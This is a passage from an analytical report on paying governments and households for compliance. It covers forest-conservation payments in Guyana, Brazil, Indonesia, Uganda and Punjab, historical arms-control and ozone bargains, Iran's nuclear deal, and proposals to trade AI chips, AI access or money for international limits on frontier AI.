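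Both sets of images showed low losses again in 2018, when the official rate was 0.051 percent. That fits a temporary shock such as El Niño better than a lasting response to the end of payments. But the incentive did not end completely in 2015, because Norway still owed Guyana about $50 million in September 2019 and Guyana could hope to find other buyers.

In December 2022 the American oil company Hess agreed to buy forest carbon credits from Guyana for at least $750 million over ten years. In 2025 Guyana submitted a new baseline, or reference level, of 141.9 million tons of CO₂ a year to the United Nations climate secretariat. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level* records that the figure fell to 32.7 million during the review. At $5 a ton, the difference would be worth over $540 million a year, which shows how much a government can gain by arguing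 for a higher baseline.

### Suspension in Brazil and withdrawal by Indonesia

*Responding to climate change and the global land crisis* notes that Norway also pledged up to $1 billion each to Brazil and Indonesia. Brazil's Amazon Fund, which its state development bank has run since 2008, receives donations for reductions in deforestation that Brazil has already achieved and spends them on conservation projects. The fund's first baseline was average clearing in the Brazilian Amazon from 1996 to 2005, about 19,500 square kilometres a year, and the fund valued the avoided emissions at $5 a ton. Brazil's space agency measured the clearing with satellites.

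Forest clearing in Brazil peaked at nearly 28,000 square kilometres in 2004 and had fallen to about 7,500 by 2009, when Norway's payments had barely begun. Most of the fall that Norway rewarded therefore cannot have been a response to its payments, though the prospect of further payments may have helped Brazil maintain its policies.

In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that oversaw the fund, and Norway stopped paying. Annual clearing rose to about 13,000 square kilometres by 2021. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund on his first day in office, in January 2023, and Norway and other donors resumed their support. By mid-2025 annual clearing had fallen below 6,000 square kilometres. Bolsonaro wanted to open up the Amazon and Lula wanted to protect it, and their policies explain both the clearing and the payments, so this history does not show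 what effect stopping and restarting the payments had.

Indonesia signed its agreement in 2010. According to *A small subset of protected areas are a highly significant source*, the deal led directly to Indonesia's 2011 moratorium on new logging permits. By September 2021, Norway had still paid nothing for reduced emissions, although the two governments had agreed on $56 million for cutting about 11.2 million tons in 2016–17. Indonesia then ended the agreement, complaining that the money had not come. Norway said the two governments were still discussing how to transfer it. They signed a new agreement a year later. Norway paid the $56 million soon afterwards and has since made further payments.

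Indonesia had reason to feel short-changed. In *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022) estimated that the moratorium's emissions cuts, valued at $5 a ton, were worth far more than the payment Norway had proposed. Those cuts were still only 3 to 4 percent of what Indonesia had pledged under the Paris climate agreement. Indonesia kept the moratorium after the quarrel, so it evidently had other reasons for doing so.

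Norway's government has extended its forest initiative to 2035 and budgeted 4.25 billion kroner for it in 2025, according to its *Third Norwegian submission pursuant to article 9.5 of the Paris Agreement* (2025).

### The Ugandan trial

A trial with many villages does not need a synthetic country for comparison. In *Cash for carbon* (2017), Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues studied 1,099 owners of private forest in 121 villages in western Uganda and chose 60 of the villages by public lottery. For two years from 2011, a local conservation group offered owners in those 60 villages 70,000 Ugandan shillings ($28) a year for each hectare they did not clear. The average owner had about two hectares.

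To join, owners had to enrol all of their natural forest, so they could not protect one patch and cut down another. The group's staff made spot checks and paid in cash at the end of each year. Only 32 percent of owners enrolled, mostly because the others did not hear about the scheme in time or missed the sign-up date. Some feared the scheme was a trick to take their land. Of those who enrolled, 88 percent kept their forest.

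The researchers compared satellite images from before the scheme with images taken about a year and a half after it began. Tree cover had fallen by 9.1 percent in villages without the offer and by 4.2 percent in villages with it. The images were sharp enough to show the loss of single large trees, which matters because many owners thin their forest instead of clearing it.

An owner could still have spared his own trees and cut down somebody else's. The researchers therefore measured tree cover across each whole village, including unenrolled land. They also checked whether owners had turned to cutting in government forest reserves. That would have made the scheme seem to work better in villages near a reserve, and they found no sign that it did. Unpaid villages close to paid ones did not lose more trees or receive more visits from timber dealers than unpaid villages farther away. The study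 could not rule out extra clearing elsewhere in Uganda, but the scheme was probably too small to affect the national timber market.

The scheme's success depended on which owners enrolled. Owners who seemed likely to keep their forest without payment, judging by how similar owners in the unpaid villages behaved, were no more likely to enrol than the others. The researchers calculated that the scheme would have saved no trees if the 32 percent who enrolled had been the owners with the least intention of clearing.

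People outside the contract bore part of the burden. Owners in the paid villages were 17 percentage points less likely to let others collect firewood in their forest, and the people who lost access were often poorer neighbours.

### The Indian trial

Rice farmers in the Indian state of Punjab have little time to clear their fields before sowing wheat, and most burn the leftover stalks. The smoke drifts over Delhi and kills tens of thousands of people a year. Burning has been illegal since 2015, but the authorities rarely enforce the ban. *Money (Not) to Burn* (Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether paying farmers not to burn would work better, with 1,668 farmers in 171 villages during the 2019 season.

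The researchers assigned the villages at random to three groups. Farmers in 51 villages got no offer. In 58 villages, farmers could earn 800 or 1,600 rupees an acre, depending on the village, but only after an inspector confirmed that they had burnt none of their rice fields. In the remaining 62 villages, the total was 800 rupees an acre, but farmers received a quarter or half of it within days of signing and could keep that part even if they burnt. Farmers had to call the inspector after clearing the field and before ploughing, because ploughing hides the ash. About 72 percent of farmers signed in each of the two groups offered payment.

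| Result | Payment wholly in arrears | Part payment in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who proved they had not burnt | 8.5% | 18% |
| Change in unburnt farms, compared with no offer (satellite estimate) | None detectable | About 8 points higher |
| Cost of each additional unburnt acre | 5,157 rupees (very uncertain) | 4,050 rupees |

The farmers who earned the payment in arrears apparently would not have burnt their fields even without it. Doubling that payment to 1,600 rupees still brought less compliance than paying 800 rupees with part in advance, although the trial was too small to be sure of that comparison. The satellite comparison between the two main groups is also less certain than the inspection results, because chance would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time if the contracts had the same effect. But farmers who got an advance reported renting more balers, machines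 that bundle the straw for removal, and the increase was large enough to account for all the reduction in burning.

More than 80 percent of farmers did not comply even with an advance payment. Renting a baler cost about 1,000 rupees an acre and other methods could cost 3,000, so an offer of 800 was too low to make participating worthwhile for most of them.

### Why part payment in advance worked better

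In the model at the start of this report, paying in advance weakens the incentive. But the model assumes that the recipient is sure of being paid and can afford to wait. Both assumptions were doubtful in Punjab. Only 13 percent of the farmers said they entirely trusted the government, and 7 percent said the same of charities and similar organisations. Fewer than half had savings of 5,000 rupees, the cost of renting a baler for a typical five-acre farm.

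Suppose not burning costs a farmer 300 rupees an acre. If he thinks there is a one in three chance that the payer will keep its promise, an offer of 800 rupees paid afterward is worth only about 267 to him, so he burns. If getting 200 of the 800 in advance convinces him that the chance is four in five, the remaining 600 is worth 480 to him, so he does not burn. The advance works because it raises his trust proportionally more than it reduces the money that depends on his not burning. If half the payment came in advance, his estimate of the chance would have to more than double for the advance to work.

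The trial gives some support to this explanation. In a survey after the season, farmers who had been offered an advance were 7 percentage points more likely to say they had trusted the payer to deliver the rest. But trust was high in all the groups by then, and the 7-point rise is much smaller than the example requires. The advance was also no more effective among farmers who were most distrustful before the trial.

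The evidence that the advance worked by easing a shortage of cash is weaker still. It covered less than half the price of renting a baler. It did not help the poorest farmers more than the others, and both groups rated lack of cash as about equally important to their decisions. The advance very probably worked, but nobody has shown why. Perhaps the measures of trust and poverty were too crude to detect a difference. Some farmers may also have felt obliged to someone who had already paid them, but the trial did not test this.

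### What the additional compliance cost

The table compares the stated price in each programme with what the payer spent for every unit that it actually changed.

| Programme | Stated price | Cost of each additional unit |
|---|---|---|
| Guyana | $5 per ton of CO₂ | About $15 |
| Uganda | $56 per hectare for two years | About $116 |
| India, wholly in arrears | 800 or 1,600 rupees per acre | 5,157 rupees, if it had any effect |
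| India, part in advance | 800 rupees per acre | 4,050 rupees |

The Ugandan figure is the average payment, $37.80 per eligible owner, divided by the 0.326 hectares of clearing that the scheme prevented per owner. About half of the payment went to trees that would have stood anyway. That is a good result for a region where owners were clearing their forest fast. Guyana had so little clearing to prevent that a smaller share of its payments almost inevitably went to trees that would otherwise have been cut.

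In India the advance raised the cost for another reason. The payer gave it to everyone who signed, including the majority who then burnt their fields. Of the 18 percent who complied, somewhat under half seem to have done so because of the contract. The payer therefore spent about five times the stated price for each additional acre left unburnt. This was no more than it spent per additional acre under the contract paid in arrears, which may not have reduced burning at all.

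Other studies of forest payments have had equally mixed results. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022) mentions that a project along the Trans-Amazon Highway halved deforestation, while other Brazilian projects achieved little. It also contrasts the Ugandan trial with another African trial, in which unconditional payments did not reduce clearing.

### Unpaid motives and behaviour after the payments end

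Payment may also weaken the reasons people already had for behaving well. In the best-known example, from 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village that might host a nuclear waste site whether they would accept it, and about half said yes. When they asked again with yearly compensation included, support fell to about a quarter. Residents may have felt that they were now being asked to sell their consent rather than do a civic duty, or taken the offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. They were only answering a survey, though, and actual payment might have persuaded more of them.

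An Israeli experiment suggests that such a change can last. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently treated the fine as the price of a service. Because the experiment tested a penalty, it is only indirect evidence about payments.

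The Indian trial shows no such harm. If payment in arrears had weakened farmers' other reasons not to burn their fields, burning should have been more common than in the villages without an offer, but satellites detected no difference. However, the trial lasted one season, and nearly all the farmers were already burning, so they had few such reasons to lose.

The researchers in Uganda took their last images while owners were still expecting money, and had no data on what happened afterwards. Their estimate of the value of delaying emissions depended heavily on what they assumed owners did next. If owners cleared faster than usual after the scheme and caught up within four years, the benefits would be 2.4 times the costs. If they caught up at once, the benefits would not cover the costs. If they returned to their normal rate and never caught up, the benefits would be almost fifteen times the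 costs.

Behaviour is more likely to last after payments end if the recipient comes to profit from it. In Quindío, Colombia, Stefano Pagiola and colleagues found in 2016 that, four years after payments ended, ranchers had largely kept the trees they had been paid to plant in their pastures. The trees gave shade and fodder, and the ranchers had already borne the cost of planting them. An owner paid to leave a forest alone has made no such investment, and has as much reason to cut the timber after the payments stop as before they began.

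### From households to governments

Trials with households provide little evidence about whether a government can deliver what it sells. A forest owner in Uganda can decide by himself not to cut down a tree, but Guyana's government has to persuade or force thousands of gold miners, who do not receive the payment, to leave the forest alone. Households in these trials also have no influence over the terms. A farmer in Punjab could not negotiate a better baseline or threaten to burn more unless the price went up, whereas governments can do both.

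Effects that are negligible in a small trial can also matter at the scale of a whole country. If Guyana restricts gold mining, miners may move to Suriname. Roopsind and colleagues found no satisfactory way to measure whether this happened.

The problem of trust applies more clearly to governments. Indonesia limited logging for a decade before it received its first payment for results. It lost patience with Norway for much the same reason that a farmer might refuse to rent a baler when the payment is only promised. A modest advance might have kept Indonesia in the agreement. But the Indian trial tested small advances to people who were short of cash, and a finance ministry that can borrow may care much less about when the money comes.

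## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares twelve bargains. In the last column, "strong" means that researchers had a comparison group or compared the same sites with and without payment. "Moderate" means that compliance began, slowed or stopped along with the payment, or that the comparison was rougher. "Weak" means that the recipient had other reasons that could explain what it did.

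| Bargain | Obligation | Payment | Timing | Who verified | Reversible? | Did the payer deliver? | Did the recipient comply? | Evidence that payment was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai, 1979 | Israel leaves; Egypt limits its forces | Airbases, arms credits, loans | During the withdrawal | American mission, then MFO | Withdrawal only by war; force limits yes | Yes | Yes, though Israel now disputes Egypt's conduct | Weak |
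| Ukraine's warheads, 1994–96 | Send them to Russia | Reactor fuel, debt relief, dismantling aid, assurances | Fuel in matched batches | Russia and Ukraine | No | Fuel yes; Russia broke its assurance in 2014 | Yes | Moderate |
| Russian uranium, 1993–2013 | Dilute 500 tons from weapons | Purchase price | On delivery | American monitors | No, once used as fuel | Yes, after disputes | Yes | Moderate |
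| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Freeze plutonium plants | Fuel oil, two reactors | Oil yearly, reactors much later | IAEA | Yes | Oil late, reactors never | Froze plutonium, enriched uranium secretly | Moderate |
| North Korea, 2007–09 | Disable plants, declare programmes | Fuel oil or equal aid | Matched to steps | Inspectors on site | Yes, within months | About three quarters | Most disabling steps; no account of enrichment | Moderate |
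| Chernobyl, 1995–2000 | Close the plant | Grants and loans | Grants before and after, main loans after | Anyone could see the stop | At a cost | Grants yes; Ukraine refused the main loans' terms | Yes | Moderate |
| Eight accession reactors | Close by fixed dates | EU membership, dismantling aid | Four closed before membership, four after | European Commission | At a cost | Yes | Closed on time, dismantled late | Moderate for membership, weak for money |
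| Ozone-depleting gases | Stop making and using them | Incremental costs | Tranches | Governments, agencies, scientists | Yes | Mostly | Mostly; illegal CFC-11 in China | Moderate |
| HFC-23 credits | Destroy waste gas | Carbon credits | In arrears | Auditors | Yes | Yes, until the market closed | Yes, but some produced extra gas | Strong for the extra gas |
| Guyana, 2009–15 | Keep forest loss low | $5 per ton of CO₂ | In arrears | Auditors, satellites | Yes | Yes, some of it years late | Yes | Moderate |
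| Uganda, 2011–13 | Leave private forest standing | Cash per hectare | Yearly, in arrears | Spot checks | Yes | Yes | 88% of those enrolled | Strong |
| Punjab, 2019 | Leave fields unburnt | Cash per acre | In arrears, or part in advance | Inspectors | New choice each season | Yes | 8.5%, or 18% with an advance | Strong |

### Which predictions hold

Of the features compared here, observability is most closely associated with compliance. Governments kept nearly every obligation that an outsider could count or see, such as shipping warheads or stopping reactors. Serious breaches by recipients occurred mostly where nobody was looking, as with North Korea's centrifuges and the CFC-11 in eastern China. Compliance in hidden activities is probably worse than the table shows, because the table counts undiscovered breaches as compliance.

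But detecting a breach does not determine how it is resolved. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) examines three disputes under treaties in which neither side was paying the other. In the early 1980s the United States detected a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk whose position broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union at first claimed the radar was for tracking satellites, but eventually admitted the violation. A later dispute over a Russian cruise missile was never resolved. Podvig and Woolf concluded that the outcome of such disputes often depends less on technical evidence than on whether both governments still want arms control.

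Matched tranches worked about as well as the model implies. The exchanges of fuel for warheads and money for uranium both survived disputes because neither side could lose much at once. Payers and recipients argued mainly over items they had left unmatched, such as Ukraine's debt relief, North Korea's reactors and the loans for replacing Chernobyl. However, matching only limits what each side can lose. In 2007–09 the suppliers matched oil deliveries quite closely to the disablement of North Korea's nuclear facilities, but the deal still collapsed after a rocket launch. Matching is also not always necessary, since Israel gave up Sinai under a treaty that did not let it wait for the American money before withdrawing.

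Unreliable payment did less damage to compliance than one would expect where recipients seem to have had another reason to comply. Ukraine closed Chernobyl before it had settled the loans, Indonesia kept its logging moratorium after quarrelling with Norway, and several countries were late in requesting money to replace ozone-depleting gases, with no expected effect on compliance. Reliability appears to have mattered more where payment was the main attraction. North Korea began maintenance at its reprocessing plant when the oil was late, and farmers in Punjab responded to an advance, although the trial could not establish that trust was the reason.

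Outsiders cannot compare the payment with the stake for most governments, because they do not know what the obligation cost them. Ukraine's asking price for closing Chernobyl reflected bargaining more than cost. The two cases with known costs fit the model. In Punjab, a payment of 800 rupees was less than most farmers needed, and most burnt their fields. HFC-23 credits were worth many times the cost of destroying the gas, and factories made more of it.

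Every government that took a step expensive or impossible to undo had a reason to comply besides the compensation. Israel wanted peace with Egypt, Ukraine wanted normal relations with the West and could not afford its arsenal, and Lithuania wanted to join the European Union. North Korea had the weakest such reason, and it kept its plants. This is a problem for anyone hoping to buy compliance, because a government with a strong other reason is more likely to comply, but the payment is less likely to be the cause.

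A dozen cases are too few to show whether compliance depends on easy monitoring, enforcement by a court or the value of the reward. Lithuania's reactor was easy to monitor, a court could enforce its closure, and EU membership was valuable, so any of the three might explain the shutdown in 2009.

### What larger samples show

Larger samples help somewhat, though their measures are cruder. *The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999) uses a list of 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to win a concession through economic or military aid. The United States offered aid in 68 of them and threatened to cut it off in the rest. The offers succeeded 51 times (75 percent).

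| Recipient | Attempts | Attempts that were offers | Offers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 51 | 30 (59%) | 26 (87%) |
| Not a democracy | 140 | 38 (27%) | 25 (66%) |

Drezner argues that democracies can make more believable promises because voters and legislatures can punish a leader who breaks one, and a free press helps outsiders check whether it is kept. The gap in success persisted when he controlled for relative power and the size of the demand, but it is fragile. In the simple comparison, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. If one more offer to a democracy had failed, that would have been one in ten. The data also measure whether Washington got its concession, which may be weak evidence of whether the recipient kept its word for years.

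Richard Haass and Meghan O'Sullivan drew a different conclusion from case studies about which governments are suitable. *Carrots and Sticks*, a draft conference paper (Elliott 2010), reports that they thought the best candidates were often countries where a few people make the decisions. Such governments may find it easier to keep their promises.

Drezner also asked why governments make so few offers. He expected them to threaten an adversary before offering it anything, for fear of strengthening a future opponent, and to threaten an ally with the loss of aid it already receives. The two Koreas fit this pattern. In 1975 the United States learned that South Korea was trying to buy a reprocessing plant. South Korea asked for $1.5 billion in loans for conventional arms, which Washington could have granted as a reward for giving up the plant. Washington instead refused the loans and threatened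 to withhold about $500 million in credit and guarantees, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. North Korea received no American aid that Washington could threaten to stop. American officials threatened it with sanctions for about a year and a half before they agreed to the reactors and oil. Regular aid to South Korea, like aid to Egypt after 1982, gave the United States leverage beyond the aid's original purpose.

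Drezner called his tests a plausibility probe, and he lacked the data to check whether offers work better within international organisations. The ozone fund and the accession treaties suggest that they do, although the trade ban and EU membership also contributed. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* provides indirect support from 22 cases since the First World War. It compares combinations of conditions, not including payment, instead of estimating averages. It finds that agreements between rival great powers were more likely to fail without delegation, which usually means giving an outside body some role in applying the rules.

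The working paper *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) studied states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. It counts a year as "roll-back" if the state closed or shrank plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, and relates roll-back to ten policies that other governments had used the year before. Agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation raised the odds of roll-back by about 80 percent, while foreign aid made no detectable difference. Petrovics infers that lasting cooperation reassures a government about its security, which a one-time payout cannot do.

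That is plausible, but the data are a poor test of conditional compensation. The aid figures cover all aid, not only money promised for disarmament. The appendix lists no roll-back years for Ukraine, which gave up all its warheads, because Ukraine had no plants of the kind the study counts. More than half of the listed roll-back years belong to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which probably closed old plants for reasons of their own. Petrovics also warns that coercion tends to backfire. The regression supports this for military clashes, which preceded both more roll-back and more expansion, but it found no clear effect for nuclear sanctions. *Theory of Nuclear Reversal* is more favourable to threats, arguing that negotiators need both rewards and penalties, backed by the possibility of military force.

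Two other works are narrower in scope. *Strategic side payments* (2012) found that fully democratic developing countries received about three times as much aid in the short run after signing a preferential trade agreement. It argues that donors pay for deeper economic reform only where they trust the recipient to spend the money as intended. This fits Drezner's finding about democracies, but a rise in aid does not show that the aid bought reform. *The politics of positive incentives in arms control* (1999), edited by Thomas Bernauer and Dieter Ruloff, examines whether it makes sense to "buy" cooperation on arms. Its case studies include Ukraine and North Korea, so it is not an independent check on the table, and it was published three years before North Korea's freeze ended.

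### Whether cheap payments are more credible

*Side Payments in World Politics*, by Ethan Kapstein, reviews earlier research, mostly on game theory and environmental agreements, and compares the theories with what governments have done. Its main finding, according to a summary by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, where Kapstein teaches, is that both sides are more likely to keep a bargain if the payment imposes little economic or political burden. They must also want different things, so that the payer values the obligation more than the recipient minds it. Payments may fail if a country can enjoy an agreement's benefits without contributing, or if either government lacks credibility. Because a country may need continuing inducements to stay in an agreement, Kapstein also thinks of a side payment as a flow, and he expects each payment in it to be small.

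This agrees with the payer's side of the model, in which a payment is safe only if it is somewhat less than compliance is worth to the payer. But a payment small enough to be credible can also be too small to change behavior, as it was for most farmers in Punjab.

In the table, a payment's monetary cost is a poor guide to whether the payer delivered it. Congress quickly approved the large package for Egypt and Israel but fought repeatedly over the far smaller American contribution to the North Korean bargain. Debt relief for Ukraine cost Russia little but still caused the dispute that nearly stopped the last warhead trains. Political difficulty explains these cases better, but it is hard to measure in advance. If the only evidence that a payment was politically difficult is that the payer stopped paying, the explanation is circular.

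### Iran's 2015 agreement as an outside check

Iran's nuclear agreement is a useful check because it is not in the table and came after Petrovics's data end. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it for fifteen years. It also agreed to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges. In return, the other countries would lift sanctions. By Baldwin's test, lifting them mainly ended a punishment, but the sanctions had become part of Iran's baseline, so lifting them could work as a reward.

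Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed the required steps on 16 January 2016, and the main nuclear sanctions ended that day. For the next two years the agency reported that Iran was keeping the main limits, although it twice held slightly too much heavy water, which some reactors use. The relief was worth less than Iran had hoped, because foreign banks were not obliged to do business there and many stayed away for fear of the remaining American sanctions.

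President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected mostly to what the agreement allowed or left out, such as the expiry of its limits and Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then gradually exceeded them. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

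Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, and they took effect again at the end of September. Iran has treated the agreement as over since October 2025. *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation* (Bekaj, 2025) argues that politicians are again turning to sanctions by default when well-designed inducements might do more. *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (Davenport, 2025), a review of a book that Bekaj co-edited, likewise notes that policymakers seldom question whether sanctions are useful.

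The recipient's side of the model fits this case. Iran complied while inspectors were watching and relief was arriving, and it went back to enriching when the relief stopped. The payer's side fits much less well. Lifting sanctions took no money from the American budget, and the United States could expect to lose the limits if it defaulted, so a payer with constant preferences would have continued the relief. But the new president valued the limits less than his predecessor had, a change the model can represent only as a lower δ. Iran still had something to withhold because it had kept most of its centrifuges in storage, but this did not deter the United States from withdrawing.

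### Why these cases are not a fair sample

Both sides accepted every agreement between governments in the table. Drezner mentions several offers that recipients turned down. North Vietnam refused a secret American offer of aid for halting its war, Pakistan refused aid for not testing nuclear weapons, and Russia refused Japanese aid offered in exchange for the Kuril Islands. Some potential payers made no offer because they thought it would be hopeless. A list of signed agreements leaves out all of these cases, so it cannot show how often payment works.

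Suppose a hundred governments face a demand. Twenty are nearly willing, of whom sixteen would comply unpaid and eighteen if paid. The other eighty are reluctant, of whom eight would comply unpaid and twenty-four if paid. If payers approached only the willing twenty, the recorded success rate would be 90 percent, although payment would have changed only two decisions. If they approached only the reluctant eighty, the recorded success rate would be 30 percent, but payment would have changed sixteen decisions. A payer that paid only governments that complied would make nine payments for each changed decision in the willing group and one and a half in the reluctant group.

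Something like the willing group appears in the history of arms control. Before the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, the US Senate had come close to ending the American programme and the Soviet Union had cut back its own. Podvig and Woolf say that some treaties ratified choices the parties would probably have made anyway. Similarly, work by Tony Killick, cited by Elliott, found that conditions on foreign aid coincide with reform only where the government already intended to reform.

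The sample is also skewed toward famous cases. Scholars return to the North Korean case because it failed dramatically and to the ozone treaty because it succeeded, but several books about the same few countries provide little more evidence than one. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their Soviet warheads with less bargaining than Ukraine and receive less attention.

Selection can also hide the success of sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way, because the states most vulnerable to them were deterred from starting one. Researchers may have no event to count when a threat deters a state in this way, whereas a successful payment usually leaves an agreement and a bill. Comparing the success rates of payments and sanctions is therefore likely to make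 payments look better than they are.

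## Offering governments chips, access or money in return for limits on AI

Developers train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, and the United States decides which countries may buy the best of them. Since 2025 it has approved large sales to Gulf states that accept security conditions and invest in America. These deals are mainly meant to keep China from getting the chips. Their published terms do not require anyone to let outsiders test a model, to cap a training run or to shut one down. Several proposals would offer these chips, access to AI models or money to other governments, including China's, in return for such limits.

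### What the Gulf states receive and what they owe

The United States used to block most large chip sales to the Gulf, fearing that the chips would end up in China. In an early exchange in 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the main AI company of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The American government helped negotiate this security arrangement.

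In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a wider framework. According to the White House's summary, the UAE would strengthen its protections against the diversion of American technology to unapproved users, and would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. That November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. It made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not list them.

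The UAE has since received much better terms. Under a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud division Core42 and listed American companies can import advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Other buyers in the country still need one. The table adds figures from Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*.

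| Recipient | What Washington has approved | Main published conditions | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025; licence-free imports since July 2026 | Controls on diversion, investment in American data centres | G42 and Core42 lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless it is renewed |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | No licence-free status like the UAE's |
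| Qatar | 300,000 chips | Up to 200,000 for American-owned data centres, the rest for the state company QAI | Approved on 23 November |

Chip deliveries are harder to count than approvals. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks compliance and keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to watch for diversion. Under a licensing system, the bureau can also refuse the next shipment, so each licence works like a tranche. It gave up that option for the approved companies, though it can still restrict sales for particular uses or users.

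The United States is also using the chips to reward the UAE for things unrelated to AI. In the rule, the bureau cites the country's help in the American war against Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States, but does not explain which of these the UAE would have to stop providing to lose the chips. The bureau also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The connection makes it harder to tell what the United States wanted in return for the chips, though it does not prove that the payment influenced the rule.

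### The demand that G42 become an American company

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies". If they do not, they must apply to keep their status. BIS would decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A*. Otherwise, Steptoe notes, the status expires automatically.

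Nobody outside the American government seems to know what the demand means. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake, which it has reportedly discussed with potential buyers. It could also put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring the companies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

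This vagueness gives Washington leverage, because it can decide later what counts as compliance. But it also weakens the incentive, since G42 cannot weigh an undefined step against the value of the chips. Washington's promise is weak too, because BIS can change the terms quickly. Export rules are exempt from the usual public notice and comment requirements.

### Chips for China with no limit on AI in return

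In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. The United States would take a quarter of the revenue but seemed to have received nothing from China in return, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Trump had secured a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security then changed how it reviewed licence applications in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

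By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, about a quarter of the number companies had applied to sell (HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026)). In July the head of the bureau told a congressional committee that very few had been delivered. One reason was that the Chinese government had at first blocked imports. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but the government wants them to keep buying from domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

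Chinese developers want American chips, but the officials who would have to accept a limit on AI may value independence from American suppliers more. This problem does not arise in the Gulf. Chinese officials will accept a limit in return for chips only if they want the chips too.

### Sharing the benefits of AI on condition of safety

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three kinds of benefit that richer countries could share:

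- resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and trained staff
- access to finished AI systems, through applications, paid connections or models that anyone can download
- money, such as a share of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them

Governments might share chips, AI access or money to reduce poverty, to help countries develop their own technology or to gain cooperation on AI governance. Only the last motive calls for conditional compensation. A donor that wants to reduce poverty will be reluctant to withhold a medical AI system because a government has refused an inspection. Dennis and colleagues suggest that tying access to compliance with safety protocols could persuade governments to join an international agreement. They also warn that powerful states could use benefits to coerce weaker ones, and that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities. They recommend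 starting with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure, which would reduce poverty but do little to restrain a frontier developer.

Another problem is additionality, or whether a payment changes what a country would have done anyway. A country without the chips or engineers to train a frontier model gives up very little by promising not to train one. Paying it may still be worthwhile if developers might otherwise move there to escape limits elsewhere. But most of the money should go to countries that already host developers or could soon do so, provided the payments do not encourage governments to start AI programmes in order to be paid to end them.

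Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from undercutting them. The ozone treaty similarly combined a fund with a trade ban on non-members, but the ban put less pressure on countries that could make their own CFCs. Exclusion from chip supplies may likewise put less pressure on China, which can make weaker chips and is improving them, than on the Gulf states, which cannot make advanced chips at all.

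In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed proposals for international AI safety agreements. They discuss incentives as one of five processes that support an agreement, along with scientific consensus, standards, audits and verification. Under the treaty they recommend, AI development that uses more than a set amount of computing power would need strict oversight, and an international network of safety institutes could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. A government would find this shutdown obligation far harder to accept than a promise to guard its chips, so the incentives would have to be correspondingly larger.

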